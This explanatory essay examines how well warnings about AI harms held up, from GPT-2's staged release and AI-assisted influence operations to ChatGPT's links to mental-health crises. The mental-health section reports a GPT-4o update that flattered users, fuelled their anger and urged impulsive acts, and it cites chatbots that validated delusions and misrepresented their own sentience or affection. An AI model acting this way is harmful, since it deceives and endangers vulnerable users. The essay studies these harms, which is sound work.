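Like the biologists who called for a pause in 1974, OpenAI's researchers gave a warning in February 2019 without knowing how often the harm would occur. They had trained GPT-2, a language model, to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given the opening of a news story, it could continue for several paragraphs in the same style. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed four malicious uses for models of this kind:

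- generating misleading news articles
- impersonating other people online
- automating abusive or faked posts on social media
- automating spam and phishing, meaning messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money.

The researchers wrote that they could "imagine" these uses, but they didn't estimate how many cases there would be or by when, so nobody could calculate m. They also mixed a forecast about one model with a forecast about a class of models. They withheld GPT-2 because of what people might do with it, but their list covered large language models in general, and they argued that the technology was making fake content cheaper to produce. Later models could therefore cause harm even if GPT-2 didn't.

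OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped to give the field more time to discuss the implications.

### A release in four steps

GPT-2 came in four sizes, measured in parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Larger versions generally produced more coherent text. OpenAI published the smallest in February. In May it announced a staged release, in which it would publish larger versions one at a time and study the effects of each.

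| Parameters | Published in 2019 | Time in public use by the November statement | Credibility score (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February | nine months | not tested |
| 355 million | May | six months | 6.07 |
| 774 million | August | under three months | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | November | none | 6.91 |

When OpenAI published the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This was almost no evidence about the full model, because the public had not yet used it. The closest substitute the public had was a copy published in August by Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University. Only the weakest version had been available for the whole nine months. The prevention confound also applies, because if the larger versions would have attracted misuse, withholding them would have led to the same lack of evidence.

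### What the monitoring could detect

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's full account of the evidence, divides the people who might misuse GPT-2 into three tiers. People in the lowest tier have little skill or money and might act out of ideology or curiosity. Those in the middle tier can program well enough to build a malicious product, such as a spam tool. Those in the top tier are skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as groups working for states.

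The team watched websites and anonymous forums where people had spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. They found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, and a few explicit plans, but no sign that anyone was writing the code. The discussion had declined by mid-May, and the participants showed little understanding of machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues thought that press coverage of OpenAI's announcement had started the discussion.

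This was reasonable evidence about amateurs, who often plan and share tools in public. It was weaker evidence about the middle tier. Programmers had already connected GPT-2 to Reddit and Discord, but the team expected that turning this into a working malicious product would take time, so misuse could still appear later. It was very weak evidence about states. The team admitted that such groups were hard to observe and that OpenAI could not devote significant resources to them. The team also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

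Suppose someone gave a 30% probability to each of two warnings. The first was that amateurs would run four campaigns with GPT-2 in the nine months, and monitors had a 50% chance of detecting each one. The expected number of detections, m, is then 2, and detecting none lowers the 30% to about 5%. The second was that states would run two operations, and monitors had a 2% chance of detecting each one. In this case m is 0.04, and detecting none lowers the 30% only to 29%. Solaiman and colleagues reached much the same conclusion without the arithmetic. They wrote that the lower tiers were a less immediate threat than they had thought, and that skilled groups might still be operating undetected.

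Searching the web for GPT-2's writing would not have been a reliable way to find misuse. OpenAI built a detector that was about 95% accurate. Suppose GPT-2 had written one in every 1,000 posts on a website, and the detector misclassified 5% of both human and GPT-2 posts. Among 100,000 posts, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag about 5,000, so GPT-2 would have written fewer than one in fifty of the flagged posts. In its August update, OpenAI said a practical detector would probably have to be at least 99.9% accurate.

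A detector that misses most machine-written text can still be useful if it almost never flags human writing by mistake. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism noticed this when they tested a detector called GROVER on extremist text from GPT-2. Suppose a detector catches only 2% of machine-written posts but wrongly flags only one human post in 10,000. If a network of accounts has 1,000 posts in total, the detector would flag about 20 if a machine wrote them all, and probably none if people did. But investigators first need a reason to suspect that network.

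### What the partner studies tested

OpenAI also gave GPT-2 to outside researchers, who tested whether it could do what the warning described. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain had each model write 300 news stories, starting from the first sentence of a New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean ship. A program removed stray text such as advertisements, and nobody picked out the best stories. About 200 people per model each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The researchers combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10.

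The averages were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the next larger model and 6.91 for the full model. Some readers noticed serious errors, and one complained that a story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea, but no reader suggested a machine had written the story. In an earlier test, in which a person chose some of the better samples, 72% of one group found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles.

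OpenAI cited the small rise from 6.72 to 6.91 as a reason to release the full model. The difference was not statistically significant, although Kreps and McCain expected it to be with more respondents. The choice of comparison matters more than the lack of significance. OpenAI had already published the 774-million-parameter model in August, so the November release appeared to add only 0.19 points. Compared with the 355-million-parameter model, the full model scored 0.84 points higher. A developer who always compares a new model with the previous release can take many small steps without ever assessing the total change. NASA's reviewers similarly judged each damaged seal against the worst damage from earlier flights.

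The Middlebury researchers made four versions of GPT-2 by fine-tuning it, or training it further, separately on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing. They asked each version to complete a sentence about the greatest danger facing the world. To check whether the results matched the ideologies, they compared the most distinctive words in each version's output and had a program sort the texts by topic. The texts fell into clear groups, with some lapses. One far-right text included several lines attacking Christianity before returning to its usual hostility to Islam.

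Both studies tested whether GPT-2 could write plausible fake news and propaganda, so they could not have found misuse that had already happened. If GPT-2 had failed, that would have been good evidence against the warning. It mostly succeeded, which, like a precursor, made misuse look more feasible. The forum monitoring, however, suggested that few amateurs were attempting misuse.

The studies did not show how much GPT-2 would help a propagandist. Governments and companies could already pay people to write false stories, who made fewer factual mistakes than GPT-2. To measure GPT-2's uplift, meaning how much it adds to what people can do by other means, researchers would have had to compare the cost and effect of a campaign that used GPT-2 with those of one that did not.

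### The first predictions five years later

Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, co-wrote the original announcement. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) judged that every misuse listed in the announcement had happened, but mostly with much better models released much later. He thought the harms had been further away than he and his colleagues expected and, so far, less significant.

He explained the delay by saying that OpenAI had asked what a malicious organisation with its own skills would do, but few such organisations exist. Misuse spread when companies built simple interfaces that anyone could use. Solaiman and colleagues had partly foreseen this in November 2019, when they warned that an easy tool for producing text in bulk could allow unskilled people to misuse language models. They added that they couldn't predict when such a tool would appear.

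Clark thought the most disruptive use had probably been filling the internet with low-grade text to make money, which OpenAI had left off its list. For *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran AI-text detectors on 5.1 million web pages collected between January 2019 and August 2026, and corrected for the detectors' errors. By August 2026, AI had written or edited text on about 24% of pages. The share had grown by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year since then. It was 27.5% among the least connected websites, such as those of small businesses, and 11.6% among the most connected.

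These figures confirm that machine-written text became common and easy to produce. They don't show how much of it is deceptive, because the count includes harmless uses, such as a hair salon using AI to tidy up its home page. They are also weak evidence about GPT-2. The study puts growth before 2023 at only 0.2 points a year, but it assumed that machine-written text was rare before 2022 and used pages from that period to measure how often the detectors wrongly flag human writing. Its estimate therefore can't serve as an independent check on whether GPT-2 text was rare.

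### Influence operations that OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI can monitor ChatGPT much better than it could monitor GPT-2. People could download GPT-2 and run it on their own computers, where OpenAI could not see how they used it. ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's servers, so it can examine what suspicious users type. From 2024, OpenAI published regular reports on the covert campaigns it had found.

OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) found that the company's services had not significantly increased the audience of any campaign it had caught. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds actors from Russia, China, Iran, and Israel attempting to use AI for propaganda* reported five such campaigns: two Russian, one Chinese, one Iranian, and one run by an Israeli company. None rated above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-level measure of how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts.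 The Record noted that Meta had reached a similar conclusion about campaigns on its platforms.

Some later campaigns had more success. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) described a Chinese operator who placed long anti-American articles in mainstream Latin American news outlets. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed a Russian campaign promoting a sham research institute, and rated it at the lower end of level 3, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*. Others still failed, and in June 2026 OpenAI found no meaningful spread from Chinese campaigns against American data centres.

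CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that OpenAI disclosed its first level 5 operation in October 2026. Russian operators set up a front research centre in Latin America and hired local staff who apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators also claimed to have impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis. A Polish report about one event led a far-right member of the European Parliament to propose banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country.

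AI does not deserve credit for all of this. KIOS's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) explains that the Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, and that only a minority of their work involved generating fake material with AI. An Iranian campaign that OpenAI disclosed on the same day is better evidence of uplift. Its operators used ChatGPT to polish and pitch articles under seven invented names, and published nearly 100 of them. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, thought such a group would have struggled much more to write convincing articles a few years earlier.

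The rise from level 2 to level 5 doesn't prove that campaigns in general have become more effective, because OpenAI may also have become better at finding the successful ones. OpenAI sees only part of the activity. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) acknowledged that operators sometimes use several companies' models in one campaign. The Russian operators' reports are also unreliable, because the operators asked ChatGPT to find events they could falsely take credit for.

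### Fears about the 2024 elections

Predictions about elections at least specified when the harm would occur. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum published a survey in which experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, a period with elections in many countries. Later that year, in GZERO Media's *Generative influence*, Georgetown University researcher Josh Goldstein described widespread concern that people would use AI to "wreak havoc" at election time. He also warned against reading too much into OpenAI's report of five weak campaigns.

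Later checks found much less than people had feared. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 known uses of AI in the 2024 elections. Half were not meant to deceive, and people could have made content similar to the deceptive half cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers had identified around major elections that year.

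Anyone who had predicted a flood of convincing fakes in 2024 should have become much less confident in that prediction. But both checks covered only content that somebody had noticed, and neither measured its effect on votes. The year was also a poor test of AI in American political advertising, because exposure was low. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-made ads in the 2024 campaign.

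### AI-made advertising in 2026

In October 2025, The American Prospect's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* forecast that AI would play a more volatile role in the 2026 midterm elections than ever. In December 2025, WPSU's *Voters to face unprecedented levels of AI-generated misinformation in 2026* reported that observers expected many more realistic fake images of candidates.

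They were right that use would grow. By 11 October 2026 the Wesleyan researchers had found 220 advertisements made at least partly with AI, costing $137 million, and they considered this an undercount. IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026) reports that only 27% carried a notice about AI. One Republican video showed James Talarico, a Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, saying things he had never said. The final spending estimate was at least $187 million, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure.

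The advertisements' effect on voters is unknown. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) bases its title on political strategists' opinions and on the losses of many candidates the advertisements were meant to help. More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, so a bad year for the party would have produced many such losses however well the advertisements worked. Some of those candidates might have lost by more without them. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare similar voters who did and did not see the advertisements, ideally by choosing at random who saw them.

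The advertisements' influence is also hard to judge from what voters say. One Texan told NHPR that the advertisements had seemed obviously fake to him and that he could not recall their details. But Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, warned that people can recognise a video as fake and still be influenced by its claims, according to UA.News' *US campaigns spent over $137 million on AI ads*.

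These advertisements are only loosely related to the original warning. OpenAI was worried about text, and mostly about people who would hide their identities. The 2026 advertisements were mainly videos by campaigns and political groups that paid for them openly. They support the general claim that AI makes fabricated content cheaper, but provide little evidence about anonymous fake news.

### Whether GPT-2 was dangerous

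The best evidence about GPT-2 itself comes from the years after November 2019, when anyone could download the full model and OpenAI's precautions could no longer explain the lack of strong evidence of misuse. By 2024 Clark attributed most of the misuse to later and better systems. GPT-2 still had the ability that Kreps and McCain measured, and some spammers or governments may have used it unnoticed. But large-scale harm over several years would probably have left some evidence, so the claim that GPT-2 was a serious danger was very probably false.

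That lowers belief in the wider claim about language models much less. Suppose that in 2019 somebody thought there was an 80% chance that people would misuse some language model on a large scale within ten years. They gave GPT-2 a 10% chance of being the first such model, and its successors 70%. Once they learn that it wasn't GPT-2, the 10% disappears and the other possibilities grow in proportion:

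0.70 / (1 − 0.10) ≈ 78%

Their belief in the wider claim falls by only two percentage points. If they had instead given GPT-2 a 60% chance and its successors 20%, their belief would fall from 80% to 50%. How much a harmless GPT-2 should reduce someone's fears about its successors therefore depends on how strongly they had expected GPT-2 itself to cause harm.

People who call the episode a false alarm can point out that no disaster followed, and that GPT-2 made basic errors, sometimes describing fires burning under water. They can add that the first five campaigns OpenAI caught reached hardly anyone, even though they used far better models. People who think the warning was early can reply that all four misuses it described have now happened, and that Iranian operators have placed articles polished with AI in real publications under false names.

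Both descriptions fit part of the record, but people can call any warning early if it has not yet come true, especially one without a date. OpenAI's researchers deserve some credit for correctly predicting particular misuses and expecting larger models to write better. The misuse forecast deserves less credit because the list was so broad that at least one case of each was likely eventually. The evidence so far favours the sceptics on severity. Nobody has shown that machine-written propaganda changed an election result, although few studies could have detected such an effect.

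Clark thought that people who understand a technology, himself included, can often foresee how others will misuse it, but have a poor record of predicting when, on what scale and how severely. He also regretted that OpenAI had not done enough experiments to support each item on its list. For example, it had tested fake news but not impersonation.

### Whether OpenAI was right to withhold it

OpenAI had to decide whether to withhold GPT-2 before knowing it would be harmless, so its harmlessness doesn't settle whether withholding it was wise. A short delay can be worthwhile even when the harm is unlikely, if the delay has little downside and would reduce the harm. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* made a modest version of this case at the time, arguing that GPT-2 probably wouldn't break the internet but could make it much worse, for instance if people used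 it to fake popular support for a cause.

It was unclear whether a delay could reduce the harm at all, because others could reproduce the model. By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had done so. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, an independent researcher named Connor Leahy planned to publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI but changed his mind after talking to its staff and others. The Brown University pair published theirs. Clark came to believe that withholding GPT-2 had led to more copies than an ordinary release would have, because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. Training a model like GPT-2 also became far cheaper. Clark put the cost at about $100,000 in 2019 and $500 in 2024, after deliberately doubling the estimates he had for both years.

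Cohen, one of the two people who published the Brown copy, also argued that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on defences, because the best tool for detecting a model's text was the model itself. OpenAI's evidence only partly supports him. In May, OpenAI had published text samples from all four sizes of GPT-2, so researchers could train detectors without the full model. OpenAI also found that detectors it built from a different kind of language model were more accurate than equally large ones built from GPT-2.

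The stronger argument for withholding GPT-2 was that it would give researchers practice before a more dangerous model arrived. Clark made this argument in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), saying that the field needed historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research and would have to create them. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, an industry group to which OpenAI belonged, called the staged release a useful experiment. Chip Huyen, an engineer at the chip company Nvidia, thought a staged release did little good for a model so easy to copy but might set a useful precedent. CSET found that many machine-learning researchers suspected a publicity stunt, while people in AI policy mostly approved.

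Withholding GPT-2 probably did little to prevent misuse. It was defensible as a trial of staged release, since it delayed other researchers' access to the full model by at most nine months and produced the partner studies. The publicity is harder to defend. Oren Etzioni, whose own institute had released a similar model in stages, praised the gradual approach but questioned the fanfare. OpenAI's monitoring suggests he was right to question it, because the coverage seems to have given forum users the idea of misusing GPT-2.

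By 2024 Clark opposed several proposals for strict regulation of AI, including licences to develop it, partly because he no longer trusted confident forecasts of its risks. He still supported the 2019 announcement's recommendation that governments systematically measure what AI systems can do and how they affect society.

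## ChatGPT: rare mental-health harms among hundreds of millions of users

OpenAI's 2019 warning about GPT-2 was mostly about people who might use a model to deceive others. In 2024 OpenAI warned about possible harm to a model's own users. In May it had launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT, a model that could hold a spoken conversation in a lifelike voice. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a report on the model's safety tests published that August, describes two connected risks. Users might treat the model as human and trust it too much, and they might come to depend on it emotionally.

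Some testers had already told the model things like "This is our last day together." These remarks appeared benign to OpenAI, but it wanted to study how such attachments would develop over longer periods. It thought friendship with a model might reduce people's need for human company, which could help lonely people but harm healthy relationships. The warning included no estimate of how often or when such harm would occur, and no mention of delusions or suicide.

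### The flattering update and the lawsuits

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please and agree. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had trained it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Before the release, automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the positive user feedback. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

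People could spot the flattery within days because it showed up in ordinary conversations, but reports of a rarer problem built up more slowly. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a Danish psychiatrist, had been hearing from chatbot users and their worried relatives since 2023, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. News organisations then described people who had developed severe delusions after long and intensive use, and called this "AI psychosis". Psychosis is a state in which a person loses touch with reality.

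In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, which they blame for his death. Raine had first used ChatGPT for homework and later confided in it, according to PolitiFact's *Chatbots' 'friend'-like qualities draw scrutiny*. OpenAI replied that he had shown risk factors for suicide long before he started using ChatGPT. Seven other parties sued in November over suicides and other mental-health crises. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits.

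### OpenAI's count

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how many users showed signs of a crisis in a given week. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025).

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people, out of 800 million |
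|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some users showed more than one sign, so the three groups overlap.

OpenAI made the count by writing detailed guides to what each kind of distress looks like in a conversation, having clinicians review them, and using a system to flag matching conversations. As with the detector for GPT-2's writing, false alarms can outnumber real cases when the condition is rare. Suppose the system catches 80% of users with real signs of psychosis. If it also wrongly flags six in every 10,000 other users, it would flag about 0.07% of all users even if only 80,000 people had real signs. If it wrongly flags one in 10,000, the same 0.07% would mean that about 600,000 people had real signs. OpenAI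 did not give the error rates needed to tell which figure is closer, and it warned that its estimates might change materially.

Only OpenAI could have made this count, because it stores the private conversations and a user in crisis may tell nobody else. Outsiders could count only the people who reached a hospital, a newspaper or a court. Psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco are now studying patients' chat logs for markers of an approaching crisis, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*.

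### Crises that would have happened anyway

OpenAI's figures measure how many people in distress use ChatGPT. They don't show how much of that distress ChatGPT caused, because people in distress also use popular products. Landymore, in *OpenAI Data Finds Hundreds of Thousands of ChatGPT Users Might Be Suffering*, nevertheless presented them as possibly the clearest insight yet into how much psychosis ChatGPT was causing.

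In American government surveys, about 1.4% of adults say that they made a suicide plan in the past year. If people who make such plans spend an average of six weeks a year planning, about 0.16% of adults are doing so in any given week, which is close to OpenAI's 0.15%. A figure of this size could therefore arise even if ChatGPT had no effect on suicide planning. But the match doesn't rule out harm from ChatGPT, because many people would never tell a chatbot about such a plan, and ChatGPT's users are not a representative sample of American adults.

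About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 of 800 million users would die by suicide in a year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone, and some of them would have talked to it about their distress. So if someone who died by suicide had confided in ChatGPT, that is weak evidence that it contributed to the death. The chatbot's replies are better evidence, because it could do harm by encouraging despair.

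If ChatGPT raised the suicide rate among its users by 1%, it would add about 720 deaths a year to an expected 72,000. With so many users, chance variation is small relative to the total, normally about 270 deaths, so researchers could detect the increase if they knew exactly how many deaths to expect. They don't, because they don't know how ChatGPT's users differ from other people. If the expected rate is uncertain by 5%, the expected total is uncertain by 3,600 deaths. This uncertainty and the harm both grow in proportion to the number of users, so further adoption would not make the harm visible.

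Comparing users with non-users does not show whether chatbots cause harm, because people who are already unwell may use them more. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, surveyed more than 20,000 people. Those who used AI daily had 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression, but the survey could not show which came first. The Savvy Gamer's *Is AI Causing Psychosis?* describes a survey of 1,003 young Americans in which those at higher risk of psychosis were more likely to use AI intensively. Their symptoms might lead them to use AI more, the use might worsen their symptoms, or both.

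### Patients and chat logs

Clinical records identify individual cases but are a poor guide to how common they are. *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use* describes how Østergaard's team searched psychiatric notes from one Danish region for mentions of chatbots, including misspellings. PsyPost's *AI and mental health* reports that the search found 126 patients. The researchers judged that chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences for 38 of them, most commonly worse delusions, which affected 11. The search could find only patients whose doctors knew about their chatbot use and recorded it.

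*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* reports a search of records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center from December 2022 to April 2026. The researchers rated 28 patients as having AI psychosis. For about 60% of them, it was their first psychotic episode. In 64%, the chatbot had mainly amplified the patient's distorted ideas.

Most of the 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o, and the researchers draw attention to that model's sycophancy. But the timing is only weak evidence that the model contributed. About 23 of the 40 months they searched came after the release, so most cases would have fallen in that period even at a steady rate. The number of people using ChatGPT also grew greatly, and doctors became more likely to ask about it.

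The conversations are more informative about how a chatbot might do harm. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 volunteered reports of harm. In 102 of them the user had delusions, and in about half of those the chatbot had validated them. In the logs collected for *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), every participant's chatbot had claimed affection for the user and misrepresented its own sentience or abilities. Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT often responded inappropriately to messages suggesting psychosis.

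These replies are precursors, like the soot on the shuttle's seals. They make it likely that chatbots worsen some people's delusions, because agreement from a trusted companion removes a check on a false belief. But they don't show how often this happens. As *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) points out, the evidence had not yet ruled out that the same delusions would have developed whatever the chatbot replied, and contradicting a delusion often fails.

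### Trials of ordinary use

Researchers can avoid the selection problem by randomly assigning people to chatbots. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked participants to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 people completed the trial. They randomly assigned each person to use text or voice, and to discuss personal topics or not. On average, participants ended slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes.

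Participants who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier and more dependent on it by the end of the study. Greater harm with greater use often suggests that the use is the cause, but these participants chose how long to talk, and those having a bad month may have talked more.

To test dose-response properly, researchers have to assign the dose. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal workings of an open model to make five versions, from cold and formal to intensely friendly. They assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version every weekday for four weeks. The friendlier versions increased attachment, and people's sadness at parting was about 6 points higher on a 100-point scale. The effect peaked at moderate friendliness, then declined, perhaps because the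 most effusive version put people off.

Friendliness had no discernible average effect on emotional health, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations. But for every 23 people who talked to a friendly version instead of a cold one, about one more came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. This pattern also occurs in addiction, so it is a warning sign, though it doesn't show that these people were addicted. Kirk and colleagues studied the general population and noted that vulnerable users might suffer more explicit harm.

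Harm to such people can have almost no effect on an average. Suppose a chatbot made one user in 1,000 worse by three standard deviations, a drastic decline, and left everyone else unchanged. The average would fall by 0.003 standard deviations, far too little for this trial to detect, but among 800 million users, 800,000 people would suffer that decline. Even large harms to many people could leave the average unchanged if the chatbot helped as many others by a similar amount.

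User satisfaction can be misleading evidence of safety. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, assigned 1,364 people to three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or with none. People with the sycophantic chatbot rated their real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among those with the neutral one, though they spent no less time with other people. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. OpenAI's user tests in April 2025 would also have favoured the sycophantic chatbot.

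The best evidence on ordinary ChatGPT use comes from an experiment that blocked access to it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used software to block more than thirty AI assistants for 625 regular ChatGPT users, for either one day or two weeks. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations and met more people in person. The researchers found no significant effect on emotional state or wider well-being.

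The reduction in loneliness was no larger for people who normally used AI for more hours a day, which is evidence against a simple dose-response relationship. It was larger for people with older accounts. Participants knew which group they were in, so their expectations may have influenced their answers. Still, the result supports OpenAI's 2024 suggestion that chatbots could displace some human contact, even though most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks.

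Other trials have been neutral or favourable. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a trial in which 183 people either talked to an AI companion or played word games for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a trial of Flourish, an app built to improve well-being, which found gains in positive emotions and sense of belonging. That is good evidence for Flourish, but not for a general chatbot that wasn't designed to improve well-being.

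All these trials lasted six weeks or less. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, for about a year and found that companionship predicted lower well-being. But the researchers did not assign anyone to use the service, and only 439 of the original 1,182 participants returned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* called the evidence on mental health limited because the research was new, samples were small and long-term studies were lacking.

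### What a larger test would need

None of these trials was nearly large enough to measure a change in psychosis. Suppose 0.07% of users show signs of it in a given week. To have an 80% chance of detecting a chatbot that doubles that share, researchers would need about 34,000 people in each group. To detect a 10% rise, they would need about 2.4 million in each. OpenAI could fill both groups with less than 1% of its users.

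OpenAI could do this without exposing anyone to a model it believed to be harmful. When a safer version is ready, the company could give a random half of users access a few weeks early and compare how many people in each half later show signs of a crisis. OpenAI's researchers have argued that users should opt in to experiments on emotional well-being, which would slow recruitment and make the sample less typical.

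Model changes that affect everyone at once provide weaker evidence, because other things change at the same time. OpenAI estimated that its update in autumn 2025 reduced undesirable replies in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. If the earlier replies had been worsening users' mental health, the share of users in crisis should have fallen somewhat afterwards. But OpenAI did not report whether users improved, only how the model's replies had changed. It also expected to keep revising its methods, so later figures might not be comparable.

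When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model, the reaction revealed emotional attachments that had been hard to see. Users protested publicly, and some described feeling bereaved. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) quotes a user who compared the new model to "meeting a new person". These attachments had formed over months of private conversations, and many had probably looked like satisfied use. OpenAI retired GPT-4o altogether in February 2026, according to The Straits Times' *California man with bipolar disorder says ChatGPT fuelled delusions*.

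Outsiders also lack the kind of national database that revealed RotaShield's side effect. Doctors have no standard place to report a crisis that followed chatbot use, and the cases are so spread out that most doctors would see few. Delusions can develop gradually over months of conversations, and they have many other causes.

### What people could reasonably believe in early 2025

The evidence available in March 2025 looked reassuring. ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users, and OpenAI had just published its first large study of their emotional well-being with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million conversations to look for signs such as loneliness and dependence. Even among about 6,000 heavy users of voice mode,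 most rarely or never showed most of these signs, but a small number showed them in more than half of their conversations.

This was good reason to believe that most people used ChatGPT without becoming emotionally involved. Together with the 28-day trial, it also suggested that a few minutes of use a day was unlikely to make a typical person much lonelier within a month. Anyone who had predicted such an effect should have become less confident.

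It did not justify believing that severe harm was absent. Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis* later estimated that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 people a year developed AI psychosis, depending on how strict the definition is. The 981 people in the trial had 75 years of use between them. Even at the higher rate, the expected number of cases, m, is 0.0075, so a trial with no cases would barely change a 30% belief in the harm. More than 1,500 recruits did not complete the trial, and anyone who fell seriously ill would probably have been among them.

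The lack of public scandal was only slightly more informative. Suppose ChatGPT caused a severe crisis in one of every 100,000 users a year, and the public learned of one case in 10,000. Among 400 million users there would be 4,000 crises a year, but the expected number of public cases, m, would be only 0.4. A year with no public cases would then lower a 30% belief in this harm to 22%. If the rate were one user in 100, m would be 400, and a year with no public cases would rule that rate out. The lack of scandal was therefore strong evidence against a common severe harm but weak evidence against a rare one. The period was also not completely quiet, since a parent sued Character.AI's developer in 2024 over the death of a 14-year-old.

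The early studies were also designed to measure harms people had already thought of. The trial's four main questionnaires covered loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence and compulsive use, but not delusions. A participant who had begun to lose touch with reality could therefore have finished the month with unremarkable scores.

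## AI and biological weapons: forecasts of a disaster that has not happened

AI developers have warned that their models might help someone carry out a biological attack that kills hundreds of people, and so far nobody has reported such an attack. One would be hard to miss, unlike ChatGPT's severe harms, each of which was a private crisis among hundreds of millions of users. But these attacks are so rare that many years can pass without one, whether or not AI has made them more likely.

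The warning combines two claims. The first is that a model can give people skills that would otherwise take years of training. The second is that some of those people want to kill on a large scale and will use the skills to do it. Experiments can test the first claim within months, but they cannot show how many people would go through with an attack.

### Precautions without proof

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than its earlier models had. Classifiers, programs that monitored conversations, blocked a narrow range of requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They were meant to stop extended, step-by-step help, not to withhold single facts that anyone can look up. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that it had not yet determined whether the model needed these safeguards, and might remove them if further tests showed it didn't.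 It later repeated that the safeguards were precautionary, and attributed the decision to use them to the model's improving test results.

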